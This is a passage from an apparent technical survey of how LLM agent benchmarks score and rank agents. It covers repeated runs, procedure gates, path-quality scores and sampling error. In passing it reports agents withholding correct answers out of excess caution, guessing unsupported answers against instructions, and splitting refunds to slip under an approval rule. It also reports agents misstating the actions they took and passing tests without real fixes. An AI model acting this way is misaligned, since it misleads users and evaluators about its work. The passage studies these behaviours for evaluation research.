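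Repeated runs expose guessing only if the guesses vary. In one run on CORE-Bench, an agent could not complete a paper's simulations, so it returned the most plausible answers to two questions, treating each as a choice between two scheduling programs. Random guesses would both be right one time in four, but this agent relied on its general knowledge of such programs and might well give the same answers every time. If an agent's guesses were right on a quarter of such tasks and never changed, it would pass all four runs on 25% of the tasks, compared with 0.4% for an agent that guesses afresh each time.

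A memorised answer passes every repetition for the same reason, and so does a bad habit that never leads to a wrong result in the test. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives discounts to some members. When a patient claims to be a Gold member, nearly every agent calculates the payment without looking up the membership. If the simulated patient is always honest, all the runs pass. The remedy is to change the facts, as with the exchange rate in the euro task. If one simulated patient lied about being a Gold member, the payment would be wrong and an ordinary outcome check would catch it.

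Repeating runs can also be too expensive. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. They could still look for lucky successes in the logs. On AssistantBench, the language model they used for this flagged 44.7% of successful runs because the agent's searches did not fully support its answer, and people confirmed 87% of a sample of 49 flags.

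Many of these unsupported answers are rule violations as well as lucky guesses, because AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess. Other benchmarks can use the same kind of instruction to make evidence a requirement for every answer. But the instruction also led some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, to withhold correct answers because they were not sure they had found enough information.

### Reporting waste separately

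Reporting cost, time or steps beside the success rate is better than combining them, because a combined score forces one trade-off on every reader. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Suppose a combined score subtracts p points per unit of cost, and that o4-mini costs one unit and GPT-5 five. GPT-5 ranks first if

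30 − 5p > 27 − p, or p < 0.75

A well-funded laboratory and a student could reasonably choose values on opposite sides of 0.75. Each can make that choice if the leaderboard lists accuracy and cost in separate columns.

Prices also change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would have raised its combined score even if every run had stayed the same. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against both dollars and tokens, and mark the models with the best accuracy for a given budget. They mark Claude Opus 4.1 on three of eight benchmarks when they count tokens, but on only one when they count dollars.

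Waste makes a run incorrect if it breaks a limit in the task. If waste delays a booking until 6 p.m. when the customer needed it by 5, the agent has not done what the customer asked. Repeated writes, such as the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld, can also make a run incorrect.

### Conditions that every valid path can meet

A grader that fails runs for broken requirements should not also fail valid runs for being unfamiliar. It can avoid this by testing only conditions that every valid path must meet, like the two checkpoints in the euro task. For refunds, a shop might require that the agent verify the customer's identity before any refund. More exactly:

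for every refund at step j, the agent successfully verified the identity of the order's owner at some step i, with i < j

Because the condition covers every refund, verifying the customer between two refunds does not satisfy it.

Kamath and colleagues write rules of this kind in a formal language. Under one rule, before an agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. The lookup has to succeed because a failed one doesn't verify the customer. But the published rule mentions only the email lookup, while the shop's policy also accepts a name and postcode. Unless another rule covers that method, an agent that used it would break the rule while following the policy. As with checkpoints, it is safer for a rule to specify the fact to be established, here the customer's identity, than the tool used to establish it.

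Suppose that before giving a refund, a shop's agent must verify the customer's identity, check that the order has arrived, and get the customer's explicit yes.

| Steps, in order | Identity verified before refund | Order checked before refund | Yes before refund | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify by email, check order, get yes, refund | yes | yes | yes | pass |
| verify by name and postcode, get yes, check order, refund | yes | yes | yes | pass |
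| check order, get yes, refund, verify by email | **no** | yes | yes | **fail** |

If the customer is genuine, all three runs leave the database in the same state. The run that verifies the customer last still fails, because the agent issued the refund before confirming the customer's identity. The four steps can occur in 24 orders. The conditions accept the six that end with the refund, while exact match would accept only one. If the shop also requires the agent to verify the customer before opening an order, three of the six remain valid, including both passing runs in the table.

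Some conditions have to cover the whole run. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the policy. For example, if refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, an agent could avoid the rule by issuing two $60 refunds for the same order. Each refund would pass a check on its own amount, so the condition has to apply to the order's total refunds.

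Designers can test their conditions on paths they already know to be valid. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests a set of rules for τ²-bench's airline tasks by replaying the 49 writes in the recorded solutions, and the rules blocked none. This is good evidence that the rules are not grossly too strict. But with only 49 writes, the true rate of wrongful blocking could still be as high as 7%, and it could be higher for methods the recorded solutions do not use.

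### Norms that nobody wrote down

People expect agents to follow many norms that no policy states. For example, few shops would think to forbid an agent from browsing a customer's old complaints while handling a refund. An expert's recorded path follows many of these unwritten norms, which is a reason to compare runs with it. However, a scorer that requires runs to match the path also enforces the expert's arbitrary choices. A designer can instead ask whether a good employee could skip each recorded step. The steps that can't be skipped suggest conditions for a correct run.

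General conditions can also cover norms that nobody thought to list. For example, AppWorld requires that nothing change except what the task calls for, which rules out every unwanted write its tests can detect. No equally simple condition exists for reads, because an agent often can't tell whether it needs a record until it opens it.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts the rules scattered across an agent's instructions and checks complete runs against them. The tool depends on someone having written those rules down.

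In other cases the rule exists, but the agent can't see the facts that decide whether it applies. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a file to a colleague who has left the project, and the departure is recorded only in a personnel system that the agent can't open. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies such actions. A checker with access to the organisation's facts judged 93% of the cases correctly, with five false alarms and 37 missed violations. Sending the file is a failure of the deployed system, but it is weak evidence of poor judgement by the model. The remedy is to give the agent or its tools the missing fact.

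People can apply the same written norm differently, as the disagreements between Im's two annotators showed. A benchmark should therefore fail runs only under conditions that its designers published before the test and that graders can apply consistently. Reviewers can report other troubling behaviour separately. If they agree that it should count, the designers can add a condition and regrade every agent's runs. Some bad runs will pass until then, but no agent will drop in the ranking because one reviewer objected to something that another would have allowed.

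## How does the choice of score change the ranking of agents?

Regrading every agent's runs under a new condition changes the ranking only if some agents break the condition more often than others. How much the ranking changes also depends on the formula that combines the outcome and path scores.

### Three ways to use the two scores

Write s for an agent's success rate, c for the share of its successes that break the gate, and p for its average path score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark can then rank agents by any of these:

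outcome only = s

gated score = s × (1 − c)

weighted sum = (1 − w) × s + w × p

Here w is the weight of the path, between 0 and 1.

Suppose agent A succeeds more often than agent B. With a gate, A loses its lead when

s_A(1 − c_A) < s_B(1 − c_B)

If agent A succeeds in 80% of runs and agent B in 70%, A ranks first by success rate. If 10% of B's successes fail the gate, B's gated score is 63%, and A falls behind once more than about 21% of its successes fail. If the same share of each agent's successes fails, A keeps its lead, even if the gate halves both scores.

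With a weighted sum, B can overtake A only if B has the better path score. It does so when the weight of the path exceeds

w = (s_A − s_B) / [(s_A − s_B) + (p_B − p_A)]

Suppose one agent has a success rate of 0.70 and a path score of 0.50, and another has 0.60 and 0.80. By the formula, they tie when the path score has a weight of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25. The first agent leads by 0.66 to 0.64 at a weight of 0.20 and trails by 0.64 to 0.66 at a weight of 0.30.

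Suppose that in the euro task, one agent always guesses the frozen exchange rate and another looks up everything but miscalculates one in five totals. The path score is the share of the two checkpoints that a run meets, and the gate requires both.

| Score | Guessing agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | **100%** | 80% |
| Gate | 0% | **80%** |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | **90%** | 84% |
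| Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | 80% | **88%** |

The weighted sum also rewards failed runs. At a weight of 0.4, an agent that looked up everything but got every total wrong would still score 40%. With a gate, that agent would score zero, but so would a successful run with a single breach. A gate therefore suits requirements better than it suits matters of degree such as efficiency.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. CORE uses it to compare the order of tool calls, and it works in the same way for agents:

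τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Reversing one pair of agents changes τ more when there are fewer agents. With three agents there are three pairs, so one reversal lowers τ from 1 to 0.33, but with eight agents there are 28 pairs, so it lowers τ only to 0.93.

### A gate that reversed two agents

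In March 2026, Cao and colleagues published Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a gate that they applied to three models on τ-bench. Each model attempted every task four times. A successful run kept its credit only if it also met six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It had carried out the actions it claimed.
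- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question or explained why it could not.

A judge running GPT-5 decided whether each condition held. The share of successes that failed the gate ranged from 27% to 78%.

| Model | Retail success rate | Successes failing the gate | Retail gated score | Airline success rate | Successes failing the gate | Airline gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
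| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 27% | 0.44 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 76% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 78% | 0.09 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 56% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 38% | 0.30 |

In the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on outcome (0.68 to 0.61) but lower after gating (0.16 to 0.27), so τ between the two rankings is 0.33. Only 24% of Mistral's successes passed the gate, and it needed about 40% to stay ahead. In the airline tasks, Kimi led Mistral on both scores. GPT-5 ranked first on both scores in retail and airline.

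The reversal comes mostly from serious faults. Across all retail runs, including failed ones, Mistral reported data accurately in 59%, compared with 91% for Kimi, and followed the policy in 50%, compared with 73% for Kimi. Mistral did slightly better than Kimi on the least serious condition, answering every question.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many conditions the gate contains. If an agent meets each of six conditions in 95% of its runs, and the conditions are independent, it meets all six in only about 74% of runs (0.95⁶). The gate also penalizes small and serious violations equally, so an agent that misdescribes a baggage rule loses as much credit as one that makes a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

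People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings by the judge (89%). They also read all 131 airline successes that had failed the gate and agreed with the judge in 94% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the mistaken failures were caused by wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". The team used a program to check the judge's findings of needless and harmful calls. It looked for calls outside the task's expected actions and confirmed about 90% of the findings. This is weaker support, because a call that the benchmark's designers did not record may still belong to a valid path.

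The reversal happened in the retail tasks, but the full manual check covered only the airline tasks. The judge would have to be much less accurate in retail to explain the reversal. If it misjudged the same share of each model's failures, that share would have to exceed 61% for Mistral to rank higher again. If it misjudged only Mistral's failures, about 21% would be enough.

A judge running GPT-5 may also be lenient towards GPT-5. The manual checks can't rule this out, because they covered only faults that the judge reported, not those it missed. But GPT-5's lead is large enough to survive considerable leniency. In retail, GPT-5 would fall to Kimi's score only if the judge had missed a fault in more than half of the GPT-5 successes that passed the gate. The judge also saw the task's reference information, which may have biased its verdicts towards the recorded solution. Judges that know the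 outcome similarly tend to factor it into their path scores.

### A quality score that lifted GPT-4o from eighth to third

*AgentLens*, a Microsoft study from May 2026, reports a much larger change in the ranking. It covers 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The method compares each run with a tree built from other passing runs of the same task. A program labels every step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges the passing runs, so that steps they share become one trunk and different continuations become branches. It treats equivalent steps as the same, for example two search commands that look for the same text. A run is never part of the tree that scores it. The quality score is

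quality = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × workflow + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Each part ranges from 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of the closest branch that the run covers. Coherence is high if the agent moves from reading to editing to testing with few reversals and blind retries. Stages and workflow compare the kinds of step and their order in the run with those in the tree, and alignment compares the individual steps. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The 122 Lucky Passes are the 10.7% of passes with a quality score below 47.

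The next table gives the published pass rates and quality scores, with ranks in brackets. The last column shows the results after a gate removes Lucky Passes from each model's successes.

| Model | Pass rate | Quality of passing runs | Lucky Passes, share of passes | Pass rate without Lucky Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) | 0.5% | 87.4% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) | 1.0% | 85.9% (2) |
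| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) | 18.7% | 62.8% (3) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) | 19.4% | 52.1% (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) | 23.2% | 46.0% (5) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) | 15.3% | 38.8% (7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) | 7.6% | 39.6% (6) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) | 4.1% | 33.5% (8) |

Every model ranks differently by quality than by pass rate, and τ between the two rankings is only 0.07. GPT-4o moves five places, and each of the other models moves one or three.

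With the gate, the order hardly changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes GPT-5.3-Codex by less than a point, and τ is 0.93. The large reordering therefore comes mainly from leaving out how often each model succeeds. The quality column covers only passing runs, so GPT-4o's score isn't lowered by its failures, which make up almost two thirds of its attempts. When the researchers average quality over all attempts, GPT-4o falls to fourth and τ with the pass-rate ranking rises to 0.43.

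The quality ranking is still useful because it measures how well a model works when it succeeds. A developer who wants good training examples might prefer it to the pass rate, but a customer who needs the bug fixed would not choose GPT-4o over Opus 4.6 based on it.

GPT-4o's third place does not seem to result from solving easier tasks, since the order by quality is the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once. A model might also benefit from a resemblance to its own other runs, so the researchers rebuilt the trees without any runs by the model being scored. GPT-4o was again third. When they allowed those runs in the rebuilt trees, GPT-4o came second and Sonnet 4.5 third, so the order at the top depends partly on which runs the program merges.

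### Where the weights and the cut-off came from

The study uses two scores. One predicts whether a run passed, and the researchers chose its four weights by trying many combinations on 278 separate runs and keeping the one that best separated passes from failures. The other is the quality score above, which produces the ranking. The paper doesn't explain how the quality score's weights were derived. It shows that small changes to the weights barely affect the predictive score, but it reports no such test for the quality score.

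The cut-off has a similar weakness. The researchers found that a predictive score of 46.4 best separated passes from failures, rounded it up to 47, and used that as the cut-off for the quality score. The quality score gives every passing run 10 points for passing, so a passing run counts as a Lucky Pass when the other parts of its score total less than 37. This procedure doesn't show that work becomes poor below 37. A different cut-off would change the 10.7% figure, and it might change some models' shares of Lucky Passes more than others.

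The weights also favour familiar methods, because coverage, stages, workflow and alignment make up 65 of the 100 points and all four compare the run with earlier successes. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation program, then fixed it and checked the fix. It scored 37 because its steps covered only 11% of the reference. The researchers classify 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as "divergent-but-valid" runs like this one. Excluding them lowers the overall share of Lucky Passes to 9.4% and does not change how the models rank on that share.

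Some other Lucky Passes probably have a wrong outcome score. In one task, agents had to fix a bug in the Python library Requests. According to the paper's case descriptions, GPT-4.1 passed after 34 steps of reading and searching without an edit, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a script to reproduce the bug but never changing the library. Either the tests accept the unrepaired code or an edit is missing from the records. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. If the tests do accept unrepaired code, better tests would correct the ranking without a path score.

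Opus 4.6's score depends heavily on what a designer counts as a fault. Of its 35 Lucky Passes, 17 were fixes of eight steps or fewer in which it wasted no steps but ran no tests. Skipping tests is risky, and a company might require them before it accepts a change, but SWE-bench does not.

### Changing the formula while keeping the parts

In a third study, *DMAIC-BENCH* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the ranking hardly depended on the scoring formula. The study gave 13 agents 97 data-analysis tasks, most modelled on factory quality control. The agents had to stop or change course when an early check failed. For example, if inspectors disagree about which circuit boards are faulty, the count of rejected boards is unreliable and the agent should not analyse it.

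The score combines four parts using a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if any part is low. The parts are whether the agent ran the required analyses, avoided unneeded ones, got the numbers right, and took the right route after each check. The score is also multiplied by a penalty for misused statistical methods, and it is zero for any agent that reads withheld data.

They then recomputed the ranking with 11 other formulas. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings through the difference d between each agent's two ranks:

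ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of agents. Like τ, it is 1 for identical rankings.

| Formula | Spearman's correlation with the published ranking | Largest move | Top three kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the four parts | 1.00 | 0 places | 3 |
| Ordinary mean of the four parts | 0.98 | 2 places | 3 |
| Lowest of the four parts | 0.98 | 2 places | 3 |
| Route counted twice | 0.99 | 1 place | 3 |
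| No misuse penalty | 0.99 | 1 place | 3 |
| Route alone | 0.90 | 3 places | 2 |

Ten of the 11 formulas kept the same top three agents, with a correlation of at least 0.98. Scoring the route alone gave a correlation of 0.90. It kept the same agent in first place but moved five agents by two or more places. By comparison, the correlation between the two *AgentLens* rankings is 0.24.

This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. No agent read withheld data, so removing the gate could not change anything. The misuse penalty applied in 19% of attempts and was usually small. Most importantly, all 11 formulas take the path into account, so the test shows that the way of averaging matters little once the parts are fixed, but not what would happen if the researchers scored the outcome instead of the path.

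The agents also shared their main weakness, which was choosing the wrong route after a failed check. On average, they took the right route 92% of the time after a check that passed, but only 19% after a matching check that failed, where every agent scored between 10% and 25%. In one task, all 13 agents correctly calculated that the inspectors still disagreed too much, but then analysed the rejected boards anyway. A fault that every agent commits about equally often lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, as the gate formula predicts.

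A change to the instructions moved agents further in the ranking than any of the scoring formulas did. When the researchers told the agents that ending a project at a failed check would count as completing it, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from ninth to third and DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from sixth to eleventh. Only two points out of 100 then separated third place from eighth, so some of this movement may be chance. DeepSeek's score fell slightly while most others rose, a difference that would not show up in a benchmark that used only one version of the instructions.

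The wording of the path condition also affects scores. Peng and colleagues count a ruled-out analysis as an error even if the agent's report warns that the result is unreliable. In a sample of 40 decisions that called for stopping or changing course, weighted to represent all such decisions, the agents were right in 17% by this rule and 50% by the judgment of experts who read the reports. Forty decisions spread over 11 agents are too few to show whether the experts would also have ranked the agents differently.

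### When nearly every agent succeeds

An outcome score cannot separate two agents that pass the same tasks. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, June 2026) found that, across five groups of benchmarks, 74.9% of comparisons between two agents on the same task were ties, because both had passed or both had failed. The success rate showed the most differences between agents on tasks of medium difficulty, and few on tasks that nearly all agents failed or nearly all passed.

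Diaz proposes comparing the two runs directly and preferring the one that made the same progress sooner. The simplest of his three measures uses the path only to break ties. It ranks a success above a failure and, between two successes, ranks the quicker one higher. If both runs fail, the one that got further ranks higher. If they got equally far, the one that got there first ranks higher.

Another measure compares the runs at every level of progress. Suppose run X is halfway through a task after 4 steps and finishes after 12, while run Y is halfway after 6 steps and finishes after 10. X is ahead over the first half of the task and Y over the second, so the runs tie on this measure. The tie-breaking measure ranks Y higher because it finished sooner.

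These measures cut the share of ties to about 35%. Across all the benchmarks, 58% of pairs of agents had statistically significant differences in success rate, while 78% did on the measure that compares every level of progress. Fewer ties could mean more noise, so Diaz also compared runs by the same model as if they came from two models, and found no false differences with any of the measures.

Diaz also tested the measures on agents whose true order he knew, which he built by adding more and more random moves to a perfect strategy in small simulated worlds. The success rate ranked 12.8% of the pairs correctly, since most of these agents eventually reached the goal. All three path measures ranked at least 94% correctly. However, random moves mainly make an agent slower, so this test favours measures that reward speed. Even a simple score that divides success by the number of steps ranked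 92% correctly.

Speed also doesn't reliably indicate soundness. In the euro task, Diaz's measures would score the guessing run, with four calls, above the reference run, with five. They would score the alternative run, with two calls, above both, but only because it is short.

Even using the path only to break ties can reverse a ranking. Diaz gives an example with five tasks, originally to show that averaging success and speed separately can mislead.

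| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds in 2 steps | succeeds in 1 step | B |
| 2, 3 and 4 | succeeds in 11 steps each | succeeds in 10 steps each | B |
| 5 | succeeds in 1 step | fails | A |

Agent A succeeds on every task and agent B fails one in five, but B wins by four tasks to one. This count gives one saved step on a task the same weight as a failure on another. That is hard to defend for customer service, where a failed refund does far more harm than an extra lookup. It would be more reasonable to rank agents by success rate first and compare their speed only when their success rates are too close to separate.

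Path data can also make it cheaper to estimate a ranking by outcome. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks, at about $10,900. Its method runs an agent on as few as 20 tasks and predicts the agent's score on the whole benchmark from its successes and six measurements of its path, such as the number of steps, the share of failed calls and whether the agent checks its work after a write. These measurements varied systematically with final scores on five benchmarks.

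On average across the benchmarks, the method's errors were 30% to 45% smaller than with a leading method that uses only outcomes, and its rank correlation (τ) with the true ranking was about 0.1 higher. The new method also selects its tasks differently, so the path data may not explain the whole improvement. In this use, the path score doesn't count directly toward an agent's rank, and an unfamiliar path can lower that rank only if it makes the prediction worse.

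### Comparing the gaps with sampling error

A reversal means little if chance could have produced the original order. For two agents with success rates s_A and s_B and n independent runs each, the standard error of the gap between them is

√[s_A(1 − s_A)/n + s_B(1 − s_B)/n]

As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than two standard errors could easily be chance.

Four runs of the same task are not fully independent, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. The table therefore gives two standard errors for Kimi and Mistral in the study by Cao and colleagues. The smaller one is calculated as if all runs were independent, and the larger one as if an agent's four runs of a task always ended the same way, so that only the number of tasks counts. The true value lies between them. The airline figures are based on 50 tasks and the retail figures on 115, assuming that the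 team ran all of τ-bench's retail tasks.

| Comparison of Kimi and Mistral | Leader | Gap, in points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, success rate | Mistral | 7 | 3.1 to 6.3 |
| Retail, gated score | Kimi | 11 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| Airline, success rate | Kimi | 8 | 4.9 to 9.9 |
| Airline, gated score | Kimi | 21 | 3.8 to 7.6 |

The ranking after gating is better established than the ranking before it. Mistral's lead in retail before gating is about one to two standard errors, so it may be due to chance, while Kimi's lead after gating is two to four. Gating seems to have separated two agents whose success rates were barely distinguishable, which fits Diaz's finding that outcomes alone discard useful information. These standard errors don't account for mistakes by the judge, so the gated comparison is somewhat less certain than the table suggests.

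Several of the reported changes in rank are too small to interpret. In *AgentLens*, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differ by 1.1 points in pass rate, with a standard error of about 3 points even if all runs are independent, so their swap of first and second place is not evidence that the two scores disagree. The gate puts Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex by 0.8 points, with a standard error of more than 4. GPT-4o trails Opus 4.6 by 42 points in pass rate, far more than chance would explain. It leads Opus 4.6 by 6.7 points in quality, and that difference is probably real too, though the paper gives no standard error for it.

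In the ranking by Peng and colleagues, the agents in third to seventh place have average scores between 0.603 and 0.582. Some of these agents' scores varied about as much between complete runs of the benchmark, with standard deviations of up to 0.020. The variation can be even larger. One agent's scores on LiveMCPBench ranged over 19 points in 23 reruns.

Newer models have replaced most of those that Cao and colleagues and *AgentLens* ranked, so their rankings are of little use for choosing an agent today. Peng and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but the sampling problem remains, and it gets worse as the leading agents' scores get closer. If two agents each succeed about 80% of the time, establishing a three-point lead takes roughly 1,400 independent runs of each. Running both agents on the same tasks and comparing them task by task reduces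 that number, because differences in difficulty then affect both agents alike.
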